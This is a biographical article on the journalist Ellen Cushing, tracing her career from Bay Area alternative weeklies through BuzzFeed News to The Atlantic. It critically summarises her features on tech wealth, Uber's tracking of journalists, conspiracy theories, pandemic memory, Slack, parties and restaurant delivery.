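# Ellen Cushing: career and writing on technology and culture at The Atlantic

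## Bay Area reporting and BuzzFeed News

Ellen Cushing is an American journalist and a staff writer at *The Atlantic*, where she covers food, social life and how people use generative AI and chatbots. Her beat is wide. *Ellen Cushing*, an author page on the history website Bunk, lists Atlantic articles from September and November 2024 on American snacking and on baseball in a changing climate. She worked at the East Bay Express, San Francisco magazine and BuzzFeed News before joining *The Atlantic* as a senior technology editor. The magazine's masthead listed her as special-projects editor in December 2020, and she later became a staff writer.

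The order of Cushing's early jobs is clear, but their dates are approximate. Roush, in *The Atlantic hires BuzzFeed's Cushing as senior tech editor*, lists her as staff writer and editor at the East Bay Express, then senior editor at San Francisco magazine, then enterprise and tech editor at BuzzFeed News for more than three years. The Express is an Oakland alternative weekly, a type of free local newspaper that runs long features with a point of view. Her bylines show that she was writing for the Express in March 2013 and for San Francisco in November 2014, and had a feature in BuzzFeed by July 2015, so she probably moved to BuzzFeed between those last two dates.

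### "The Bacon-Wrapped Economy"

In *The Bacon-Wrapped Economy*, a feature for the East Bay Express, Cushing asked what happens to a region's culture when people in their twenties bring a great deal of money to it. The feature cites a housing report of 11 March 2013, and the blog The Great Kladderadatsch (2013) discussed it under her name on 21 March, so it came out between those dates. She spent several months on it and did more than two dozen interviews. She does not name most of the tech workers she quotes.

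The article opens at a luau-themed Google office party in Mountain View, where the company had staff dig pits in the lawn to roast pigs and brought in a wave machine so employees could try surfing. Cushing had heard many such stories, and she treats them as signs of something larger. She grants that the rich have always spent too much, but argues that the Bay Area's new rich lacked the commitments of the people they were replacing, and that everyone else would have to live in the world their spending created.

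The arts are her main case. Fundraisers at two theatres told her that young donors wanted measurable results for their money, and Susan Medak, managing director of Berkeley Repertory Theatre, compared "impulse philanthropy" to buying the sweets and magazines beside a supermarket checkout. Cushing's example is Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to a project and usually get something in return. By her account, it was handing out about twice as much as the National Endowment for the Arts, the federal arts agency. Its great success had been Pebble, a watch that connects to a phone, which drew more than $10 million in a few weeks. Pebble's backers get a watch, while patrons who write a cheque to the symphony get nothing in particular but allow it to plan for next year. Cushing's own conclusion, which Medak had not drawn, is that institutions may disappear if people stop giving money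 to build them. The San Francisco Symphony had just reported four years of deficits, and its musicians were on strike.

Cushing cites a count in which only four of the fifty most generous American donors of 2011 worked in tech, although thirteen of the fifty richest Americans on the 2012 Forbes list had made at least part of their fortunes there. These figures describe billionaires, but her thesis concerns salaried engineers. For the engineers, she relies on what fundraisers and the workers themselves told her. One worker thought his acquaintances would sooner look at a stencil on the street than go to the symphony. Cushing also gives the obvious counterexample of the Bay Lights, an $8 million installation of 25,000 LEDs on the Bay Bridge, to which the head of Yahoo and the founder of Zynga had contributed, but she considers such donors older, richer exceptions.

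The feature is more convincing about the people who served the newly rich. Molly Rabinowitz, a San Franciscan in her early twenties, had made a living for a while running errands that customers ordered through an app. Two young Google employees hired her to wash and iron their clothes, including T-shirts, while they worked from home. For another customer, she bought 3,000 Diet Cokes and built a pyramid out of the cans in the lobby of a start-up. Rabinowitz estimated that this cost at least several hundred dollars, and thought nobody involved cared because it wasn't their own money or there was too much of it to matter. Cushing found similar demand in restaurants, where the manager of one near Twitter's new headquarters reported growing interest in private whiskey tastings.

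Almost nobody Cushing asked would admit to being rich. A 24-year-old Google employee with a salary in the low six figures disliked the word but agreed that he made a great deal of money. Cushing sets such answers beside two figures for 2011: a median income of $32,581 for American men between 25 and 34, and an average salary of just under $100,000 for tech workers in Silicon Valley. The comparison is loose, since it sets a national median for an age group against a regional average for one industry. A fairer comparison would probably narrow the gap but would hardly close it. She argues that people who wear hoodies and don't feel rich also don't feel the obligations of the rich, such as supporting the opera.

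In one passage, Cushing checks a story that suited her. The Wall Street Journal had reported that a man in an expensive Manhattan steakhouse passed a table of models a napkin with an email address that seemed to boast of his wealth. Cushing tracked him down in London. His first name was Rich, and he told her he had chosen the address because people could not make out his surname, Pleeth, over the phone. She believed him and printed the explanation. To present the other side of her argument, she then cited his view that people in tech are not flashy in the way bankers are.

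The last part of the argument is about time. Carl Richards, a financial planner in Utah with clients in tech, told Cushing that when he mentioned risk, they thought of a share price falling from $300 to $250, while he meant a fall to zero. He also said some of them found it unusually hard to do an exercise in which people picture their lives decades ahead. Several of the people Cushing interviewed spent nearly all they earned each month, and none feared losing a job. She extends the point from their savings to the region, which is a large step from one planner's impressions. Still, she does not want the boom to end. The dot-com bust had gutted parts of San Francisco, and she points out that a crash does not undo gentrification.

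The feature quickly found readers. MetaFilter's *The Bacon-Wrapped Economy* (2013), a post on a link-sharing forum, linked to it on 24 March. The poster's summary focused on the cultural effects, which the poster found more interesting than the familiar rise in rents. SFAQ's *The Bacon-Wrapped Economy* (2013), a response from an art publication, took Cushing's side in angrier terms than her own and suggested that the man who preferred stencils pay for an art foundation. The Great Kladderadatsch was more critical, comparing her feature with Rebecca Solnit's essay on Google in the London Review of Books and David Talbot's article on tech in San Francisco magazine. It complained that all three lamented the changes but only Talbot came close to proposing a remedy. That criticism is fair to Cushing's piece, which ends with the parties still going on.

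### The Kalanick profile and the ride records

Cushing had briefly mentioned Uber in the 2013 feature, describing it as a car service that cost about 50 percent more than an ordinary one. She also noted that its founder, Travis Kalanick, used a detail from the cover of Ayn Rand's novel *The Fountainhead* as his Twitter picture. In November 2014 San Francisco magazine, where she was by then an editor, published her profile of him, "The Smartest Bro in the Room". Longform, an archive of long magazine articles, lists it under business and tech. Her sources included current and former Uber employees, and what some of them told her about her own safety as a customer soon drew more press coverage than a profile usually does.

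On Friday 14 November 2014, Emil Michael, a senior vice president at Uber, talked at a private dinner in New York about exposing the private lives of journalists who wrote unflattering things about the company. A BuzzFeed editor attended, and BuzzFeed's editor-in-chief, Ben Smith, published the remarks the following Monday. According to KWBU's *Uber Exec In Hot Water After Suggesting A Journalist Smear Campaign* (2014), Michael believed he was speaking off the record, and he singled out one woman who had criticised Uber on the site Pando Daily. Kalanick disowned the remarks in a series of tweets.

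That Tuesday, Cushing published her own post, in which she wrote that current and former Uber employees had warned her that senior people at the company might look at her ride records. According to Business Insider's *Uber Employees Allegedly Warned Another Journalist*, the warning came while she was researching the Kalanick story, and her sources thought the records would not be hard to access. Cushing did not know whether anyone at Uber had looked at them, and she acknowledged that her sources might have been "overzealous".

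Under the Uber privacy policy that took effect in July 2013, the driver's phone sent the passenger's coordinates to the company's servers throughout the ride. According to the policy, most such devices were accurate to within 50 feet. Anyone with access to a journalist's trip records could therefore work out where she had gone and perhaps whom she had met. For a writer whose sources were Uber employees, the risk was as great for them as for her.

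Other cases made the warning more believable. Gibson (2014), in *Uber investigating top executive over privacy violations*, described an internal system called "God View", which showed the location of Uber's vehicles, and reported that the company was investigating a New York executive for tracking a reporter without her permission. The executive was Josh Mohrer, Uber's general manager in New York, and the reporter was Johana Bhuiyan of BuzzFeed. Talking Points Memo presented Cushing's account alongside Bhuiyan's and an older one from the entrepreneur Peter Sims. While Sims was riding through New York, an acquaintance began texting him his exact whereabouts from an Uber launch party in Chicago, where guests could watch his car on a screen. These cases support what Cushing's sources told her about access, but they don't show that anybody used it on her.

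Uber responded that Wednesday with a general statement to the press that did not address her case. The company said that its privacy policy applied to all employees, that they could use riders' data only for "legitimate business purposes", that security specialists audited access, and that violations could lead to dismissal and legal action. It had posted a longer version on its website the day before, giving as examples of legitimate purposes solving problems for riders and drivers, paying drivers, watching for fraud, and troubleshooting bugs. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, later attached that post to a complaint against Uber.

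Looking up a critical reporter's trips fits none of the four, but they were only examples. The privacy policy that customers had accepted was looser, letting Uber collect location data for "internal business purposes" that it did not define. Uber's reply did not contradict Cushing. Her sources had told her that looking up trips would be easy, and the company answered that it was forbidden. Mohrer's case suggests that both were true. In January 2016, Fortune (2016) reported that New York's attorney general was about to announce a settlement with Uber over its privacy practices, after a 14-month inquiry. The magazine traced the inquiry to BuzzFeed's reports about Mohrer and did not mention Cushing's post.

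### BuzzFeed News

Cushing next worked for BuzzFeed, which had broken both Uber stories. In July 2015 it published her feature "Sexts, Hugs, and Rock 'N' Roll," about DigiTour, a travelling show whose cast of seven teenage boys and one girl had become famous on social media and could together sell out arenas. Cushing went to see the show and talked to its performers and organizers. The MetaFilter discussion *I am become Tiger Beat, Destroyer of Vocal Cords* (2016), which began almost a year later, quotes the article at some length.

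Cushing watched a boy named Hayes do a dirt bike stunt on stage and then little else for about half an hour. He did not sing, act, play an instrument or tell good jokes, but the crowd did not mind. Cushing concluded that the cast mostly just appeared on stage rather than performing, and that the show existed mainly so the boys could mug and the audience could scream. DigiTour's chief executive, Meridith Valiando Rojas, who was 30, similarly told her that some of these teenagers' talent was in relating to their audience.

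Cushing attributes the appeal to the fans' age. She argues that sex is still frightening at 8 or 12 or 15, and that a girl wants only the thrill of standing close to her idol. Social media offered a version of that closeness every day, but it burdened the stars, because hundreds and sometimes thousands of strangers confided in them, often about serious problems. One interviewee, Carrie, described girls who wrote to say that they had been clean for a month or two, or had stopped cutting themselves, because of the person they were writing to.

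Some of the forum's readers thought that none of this was new, since girls had screamed at the Beatles on television half a century before. A commenter called Diablevert made the better argument that Frank Sinatra could shut the dressing-room door, whereas these teenagers had to be themselves in public all day, with no song or film to stand in for them. The passage about the confidences supports this, because Hayes, unlike a singer, had no records that a fan who wrote about her self-harm could go back to if no reply came.

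Most of Cushing's work at BuzzFeed News did not carry her name, because she was its enterprise and tech editor. Enterprise stories are ones that reporters develop themselves, often over months, instead of covering announced events. Roush credits her with managing a team of investigative reporters and leading the newsroom's enterprise reporting on sexual assault and harassment, though he names none of the stories. In Oakland she had gathered the interviews and made the argument herself, but at BuzzFeed News she was responsible for other people's reporting, on a subject where a mistake could hurt the person who had come forward as well as the person accused. She held that post when The Atlantic hired her to edit its technology coverage.

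## Editor at The Atlantic: the San Francisco bureau and special projects

On 3 May 2018, *The Atlantic* announced that it had hired Cushing as a senior technology editor, starting in June. According to Roush, she was to help set up and lead a new bureau in San Francisco, as the magazine took on more reporters and expanded its coverage of Silicon Valley. Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor-in-chief, and Adrienne LaFrance, who then edited the magazine's website, said in a statement that, of all the candidates they had considered, Cushing had "the most developed and sophisticated ideas" about how to carry out the expansion.

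Her job was to shape the magazine's reporting on the companies, people and shifting centres of power in Silicon Valley. She would work under Ross Andersen, who edited the science, technology and health sections. Two of her writers, Alexis Madrigal and Alana Semuels, were already in the Bay Area, and a third, Taylor Lorenz, was to join from The Daily Beast at the end of May. The magazine planned several more hires for the bureau that year. Cushing had been writing about the effects of tech money on the region since at least 2013.

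In August 2019, Cushing was still leading technology coverage and had recently taken on experimental features as well, Zacharias (2019) reported in *Kaitlyn Tiffany joins The Atlantic's tech team*. Tiffany, the desk's new staff writer, came from Vox, where she had written about consumer culture. Tiffany was to cover internet culture, a subject closer to Cushing's feature on teenage social-media stars than to the centres of power in the 2018 announcement.

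Cushing became special-projects editor within the next sixteen months. She is the only person with that title on a copy of The Atlantic's masthead, its published staff list, from 18 December 2020. By then Paul Bisceglio was editor for health, science and technology together, and Andersen had become a deputy editor. Madrigal and Tiffany were still staff writers, but Semuels and Lorenz were no longer listed. The experimental features of 2019 look like the start of Cushing's new job, though she may have received the title much later.

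### "I Was a Teenage Conspiracy Theorist"

Cushing also published occasional articles of her own between 2020 and 2022, on varied subjects. Bunk lists one from July 2022 about Helen Keller, part of a series in which current Atlantic writers reflected on contributors from the magazine's archives.

The most personal of these articles is "I Was a Teenage Conspiracy Theorist", from May 2020, in which Cushing describes from memory what it was like to be a believer. Its subtitle, as given by Longform, suggests asking a 14-year-old girl why wild conspiracy theories are so hard to resist. The essay was part of "Shadowland", a project on conspiracy thinking in America. LaFrance, by then the magazine's executive editor, wrote the project's cover story for the June issue about QAnon, a growing movement whose followers believed that Donald Trump was fighting a secret ring of child abusers among the powerful.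 In *Listen*, an episode of the magazine's podcast *Social Distance*, Hamblin and Wells (2020) talked to LaFrance about the project and how disinformation was adding to people's uncertainty over COVID-19.

She sets the essay in Berkeley, California, between the attacks of September 2001 and the start of the Iraq War. The Journal's *Your evening longread* (2020), a reading recommendation from an Irish news site, quotes her description of the place. Graffiti on the pavements included calls to demand the truth about the attacks and to stop "chemtrails", chemicals that some people believe aircraft secretly spray on the public. The city council declared the sky over Berkeley a zone free of space-based weapons. Cushing adds drily that, as far as she and her friends could tell, this did not affect the Pentagon's planning. Radio presenters and her friends' parents hinted at Vice President Dick Cheney's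 financial interests and at the real reasons for the coming war.

She attributes her teenage belief in conspiracy theories largely to her surroundings. She writes that she lived in a filter bubble long before the term existed. The term usually refers to websites showing people more of what they already agree with, but hers consisted of a city council, a radio station and other people's parents. Everyone in it took for granted that the government was lying and that the elites were gathering power, so paranoia seemed justified. A teenager could become a conspiracy theorist just by taking the beliefs of the adults around her further than they did.

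The essay challenges the view that social media is the main cause of conspiracy theories, a notable argument from an editor who had run a technology desk. Platforms can still contribute by connecting a teenager with other believers when there are none in her town. One person's memories also can't show how common her experience was, and plenty of children must have grown up in Berkeley in those years without worrying about chemtrails. The essay is better at explaining why the ideas were plausible. Doubts about the case for war were reasonable, but the people who voiced them might also pass on false stories, and a 14-year-old had no easy way to tell the two apart.

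### "Late-Stage Pandemic Is Messing With Your Brain"

Ten months later, Cushing again started from her own state of mind, but this time she consulted neuroscientists about it. In *Late-stage pandemic is messing with your brain* (2021), published in The Atlantic on 8 March, she argued that a year of stress and monotony was making people forgetful, even those who had spent it in comfort.

Cushing noticed her forgetfulness on a Friday night in late December, when she couldn't remember what she used to do on weekends. She kept having lapses after that, such as walking into the kitchen without knowing why and, while working on the article, cleaning her glasses with nail-polish remover. She began a list of questions she could now answer only after a moment, or not at all, including what time parties end, how tall her boss was, and whether babies are heavy.

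Other people told her similar stories. Inny Ekeolu, a 19-year-old student from Ireland, was forgetting how to do ordinary things such as swiping a bus pass, and had failed to recognise a close friend in a photograph. Rachel Kowert, a research psychologist in Ottawa, had long eaten dinner with her neighbours every Friday, but when one of them mentioned it, she had no memory of it. Jen George, who teaches at a community college in Maine, kept losing her train of thought mid-sentence. Her son, a third grader, kept leaving his books and lunch at home, though he was attending school in person and eight-year-olds also forgot such things before the pandemic.

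Cushing treats all this as one fog, but it seems to include two kinds of forgetting. The lost dinners and the bus pass involve habits that people had stopped needing. Tina Franklin, a neuroscientist at Georgia Tech, told her that brains are very good at forgetting what isn't a priority. Cushing writes that the pandemic had put bus rides and restaurants into deep storage and moved social distancing to the front of the closet. Recall should therefore return when the old habits do, which she calls the good news.

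It does not explain why somebody would lose the thread of a sentence, since people went on talking all year. Cushing's explanation for that is stress. Franklin said the pandemic was giving people small doses of unpredictable stress all the time, and her own research had shown that stress changes the parts of the brain that control learning, memory and executive function, which includes planning and self-control. Mike Yassa, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Irvine, went further: "We're all walking around with some mild cognitive impairment." Mild cognitive impairment is also a diagnosis, given mostly to older people whose memory or thinking has measurably declined, but Yassa was probably speaking loosely. Cushing tells her readers that the pandemic was too recent for rigorous studies of its effects on thinking, so the scientists were extrapolating from earlier work on trauma,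 boredom, stress and inactivity.

Boredom plays a surprisingly large part in the argument. Franklin told Cushing that long boredom is itself very stressful, and that leaving the house, commuting and bumping into people are associated with synaptic plasticity, the brain's ability to form new connections. Cushing supports this with experiments from the 1960s by the neuroscientist Marian Diamond, in which rats that grew up with toys and playmates consistently did better in mazes than rats from other cages. The comparison with people is suggestive at best, because Diamond's rats had been raised in their cages, while Cushing's readers had lived ordinary lives for decades before their one bad year.

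The figures Cushing cites are about mood more than memory. A Census Bureau study found that the share of Americans with symptoms of anxiety, depression or both roughly quadrupled between June 2019 and December 2020. Long-term studies of people who lived through Chernobyl, the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina found raised rates of mental-health problems, in some cases for more than ten years. Natasha Rajah, a psychologist at McGill University, linked mood to memory, telling Cushing that the forgetting might come from stress, grief, boredom or depression, or from several at once. Her explanation is sensible, but it leaves open how much each factor matters.

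Discourse Blog repeated the Census Bureau figure with a "No kidding!" and placed the article in a growing "Brain Bad Canon", alongside a New York Times piece on parents. The Times piece included more direct evidence from Moïra Mikolajczak, a psychologist in Belgium who studies parental burnout. She said that chronically high levels of the stress hormone cortisol can impair memory in healthy adults.

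Cushing describes herself as obscenely privileged. She had savings, a support network and a job she could do from home, and on most days she rated her mental health as better than "fine". She still felt as though she had spent the year being pushed through a pasta extruder. At times she imagined herself as a character doing tasks as they appeared in *The Sims*, a video game in which the player directs the daily lives of simulated people. She found that the third version had recorded memories automatically, but so badly that players lost their saved progress. *The Sims 4* therefore records only the memories that players enter by hand. Kowert, who studies video games, told Cushing that people were now "trapped in our dollhouses". Kowert had played *The Sims* on and off for years but always gave up because it was too repetitive.

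People online called the condition "smooth brain" and meant it as a compliment. One popular image showed a glossy raw chicken breast beside a wrinkled, healthy brain from a biology textbook, with a caption to the effect that those who cannot think cannot be sad. Cushing takes the joke as a wish for a break from mass grief. Her reading is good, and it is the only part of the article that a technology editor was especially well placed to write.

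She ends by looking forward to a party where she will kiss her friends, try their drinks and perhaps find out whether babies are heavy. She expects her brain to be wrinkled again by then. She was right to be hopeful if the trouble is mostly disused habits, but the disaster studies she cited earlier are less encouraging, since some of the people in them were still struggling a decade later.

### "Slackers of the World, Unite!"

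That autumn, Cushing (2021) returned to the technology business with *Slackers of the World, Unite!*, an article about Slack, a chat program that many offices use instead of email. According to its subtitle, the article explains why employees love the software and bosses don't. It is dated 12 October, and The Atlantic (2021) also ran it in the November issue.

She opens with Andela, a start-up that recruited and trained African engineers and placed them with Western tech firms. Its staff and clients worked in many time zones and needed to share information and make decisions without all being online together or getting overwhelmed by email. In 2014 its executives chose Slack, whose maker had become one of San Francisco's most fashionable new companies by promising to make communication at work more open. Communication at Andela did become more open, and the company both did its business and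 formed its culture on Slack.

Andela's fellows, as the company called its engineers in training, came to agree that it was mistreating them. At first they used private message groups to settle their priorities before big meetings, so that they could face the senior managers as a bloc. After the invitations to those meetings stopped, the fellows set up a private Slack channel to air their grievances, especially about pay. Cushing writes that the executives understood the consequences of their decision only much later.

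In *Slackers of the World, Unite!* she extends the argument beyond companies that use Slack. She claims that everyone now lives and works in a world it helped to create, where people value openness, never quite stop working, and are much the same person in the office as outside it. In this world, she writes, things sometimes go very wrong, "especially for people in power". The Andela case supports this, although privacy helped the fellows there, not the transparency that Slack had advertised. They could organise inside the company's own software, in a channel that their managers had not joined.

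It is harder to say how much of this Slack caused. Simon, in *Slack and Its Ilk Shine a Light on Organizational Problems. Be Thankful*, replied that programs like Slack bring existing problems in a company's culture to the surface. He wrote that some leaders oppose them for that reason, which he thought was a big mistake. Cushing's account of Andela gives him some support, because Slack did not set the fellows' pay or take them off the list for meetings. But a company can easily ignore a grievance that each engineer holds alone, in a different time zone. Slack gave the fellows a place to find out that they agreed, which probably made the software dangerous to their bosses more than any general openness did. The managers made things worse for themselves when they stopped inviting the fellows to meetings, where they could have heard the complaints in person.

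## Staff writer: food, social life and chatbots

By December 2025 Cushing was a staff writer at The Atlantic, which described her that way when she and her colleague Yasmin Tayag answered questions about food history on Reddit. She took the job after December 2020, when she was still special-projects editor. She may already have had it in the autumn of 2024, when she published two articles less than two months apart, but those aren't proof, because she had also written for the magazine as an editor.

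The first of the two, "How Snacks Took Over American Life", came out on 6 September. Bunk's list of her work gives it a subtitle about the rhythms of the day, which suggests that she was as interested in mealtimes as in the food. "Climate Change Comes for Baseball" followed on 2 November and was about how a summer sport will adapt. Over the next year she wrote about two more American habits, going to parties and eating in restaurants, and argued that both were in trouble.

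### "Americans Need to Party More"

Cushing begins *Americans Need to Party More* (2025) with what she expects her readers to know already. In the opening paragraph, which appears on RealClearBooks dated 7 January, she jokingly describes Americans as friendless, undersexed, sick of online dating and so seldom in conversation that their mouths have begun to close over. She also notes that the surgeon general had called loneliness an "urgent public health issue" and that roughly one in eight Americans reported having no friends.

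For everyone else, she borrows an explanation from her colleague Olga Khazan: people have friends but never see them. Life has become more frantic, and religion and civic clubs organise less of it, so people have to schedule every meeting. A party is a sensible answer because one person picks the date and a dozen others only have to turn up.

Her most striking figure is that just 4.1 percent of Americans attended or hosted a party or ceremony on a typical weekend day or holiday in 2023. It comes from the appendix tables of the American Time Use Survey, a government questionnaire about how people spend their days. An essay on Readwise, a service for saving passages from one's reading, repeats the figure and then converts it to one in 25 households with plans on any given weekend. That estimate is too low because respondents each report on a single day. If people were equally likely to go to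 a party on Saturday and on Sunday, and the two were independent, about 8 percent, or one person in twelve, would go to at least one over the weekend.

That is still not many, but a figure for one year can't show that parties are in decline. Cushing's evidence for the decline is the time Americans spend socialising in person, which she says has plummeted over the past decade. The Readwise essay also reports that the survey's next estimates, published later in 2025, strongly supported her.

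The Common Reader's *The Death of Parties Has Been Greatly Exaggerated* is more sceptical about the general argument. It reviews the causes that the journalist Derek Thompson listed in July 2025, including stress at work, parenthood and screens. It also considers young people's retreat from alcohol and sex, both of which people used to find at parties. It then asks what counts as a party, and allows that a Rotary club lunch might.

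Cushing's figure of 4.1 percent depends on the definition used. Somebody who had two friends over for dinner would probably tell the survey that they had been socialising, and so would not be counted. A broader definition would produce a higher figure. It might also show a steeper fall, because Khazan thinks civic clubs like the Rotary are among the institutions that have lost their place in people's weekly routines.

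The phrase "party deficit" was still in use sixteen months later, when Salon (2026) credited it to The Atlantic in an article about a man who coaches people in how to party. Salon complained that far fewer Americans now deliberately spend time with strangers. A large enough party might fix that, but better scheduling among friends would not.

### "The Innovation That's Killing Restaurant Culture"

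In October 2025 The Atlantic published an article, probably by Cushing, arguing that food delivery had turned the country into "a nation of order-inners". The Atlantic's own newsletter, excerpted in Briefly's *How Delivery Ate the Restaurant*, names her as the author. Newser's *Delivery Apps Might Just Destroy the Restaurant Biz* (2025) credits Amanda Mull, but the magazine is more likely to be right about who wrote for it.

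Cushing argues that delivery, which began as a clever fix for busy people, has changed what restaurants are for. Newser's summary traces the story to early figures such as Collin Wallace, whose start-up Grubhub bought in 2011. Now chefs design dishes to survive the trip to a customer's home, and some waiters stand behind counters. About a third of full-service restaurants have altered their premises for delivery, adding separate entrances, bike parking or banks of lockers. Cushing sees serving a meal as an act of care, and she writes that a restaurant that doesn't serve people "isn't really a restaurant".

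The figure that most readers repeated came to Cushing from the National Restaurant Association, a trade group, which reported that customers ate nearly three out of every four restaurant orders away from the restaurant in 2024. This includes takeout and drive-throughs, so it is weak evidence about the apps. Her figures on delivery are more relevant. The share of customers using it more than doubled between 2019 and 2024, and 41 percent of respondents to a poll by the association called it essential. But the comparison begins just before the pandemic closed dining rooms, so some of the growth must come from habits that people formed when they had no choice. The figures can't be used to separate that growth from growth due to the apps' convenience.

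Her account of the money is stronger. According to Slashdot's *How Delivery Is Destroying American Restaurants* (2025), which summarises the article, delivery companies take commissions of 5 to 30 percent and charge further fees for payment processing, advertising and placement in search results. Shannon Orr, who runs eight restaurants on the West Coast, told Cushing about one that sold $1.7 million of food through delivery in a year. The delivery companies received $400,000 of that, nearly 24 percent. The restaurant had been one of Orr's most profitable but made no profit in 2024.

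The trade press objected within days. Restaurant Business' *Restaurants are hurting, but delivery is not to blame* accepted that the industry was struggling but called delivery a convenient scapegoat. It argued that there was little evidence the apps were reducing dine-in business, and that restaurants reported little overlap between their delivery and dine-in customers.

If that is so, a delivery order is mostly an extra sale, and the dining room would be just as quiet without it. Orr's restaurant doesn't settle the matter, because its profits could have vanished for either of two reasons. Regulars may have stopped coming in and begun ordering through an app that took a quarter of the bill, as Cushing's argument requires, or food and wages may have cost more. To tell which, one would have to know how its dine-in sales changed. Still, the objection is about how many people come in, and part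 of Cushing's case is about their experience once they are there. A menu built around dishes that travel well is a loss to them even if every seat is taken.

One reader made a similar discovery in the replies to alyaza's post *The Innovation That's Killing Restaurant Culture*, which shared the article on a food forum. This reader, who was still cautious about COVID and identified as agoraphobic, had found takeout very helpful. They already ordered food that would hold up for half an hour in a container, but had never realised that restaurants were choosing their dishes the same way. Another commenter doubted that America had ever had a restaurant culture.

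### Generative AI and chatbots

No confirmed Cushing byline appears on an article about generative AI, chatbots or AI companions, so whether she covers these subjects, and what she thinks of them, is not established. Damon Beres (2025) starts from the same decline in socialising as Cushing's essay on parties in *Get a Real Friend*, an Atlantic article about people who turn to chatbots for company, and worries especially about children. This overlap is not evidence that Cushing agrees with him about chatbots.

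In 2024 The Atlantic signed a deal that lets OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, use its archives as training data. Those archives presumably include Cushing's articles. The magazine discloses the deal in its articles. Nicholas Thompson, its chief executive, defended the decision in The Verge's *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI* (2024), saying that AI was coming quickly and The Atlantic wanted a part in the transition.
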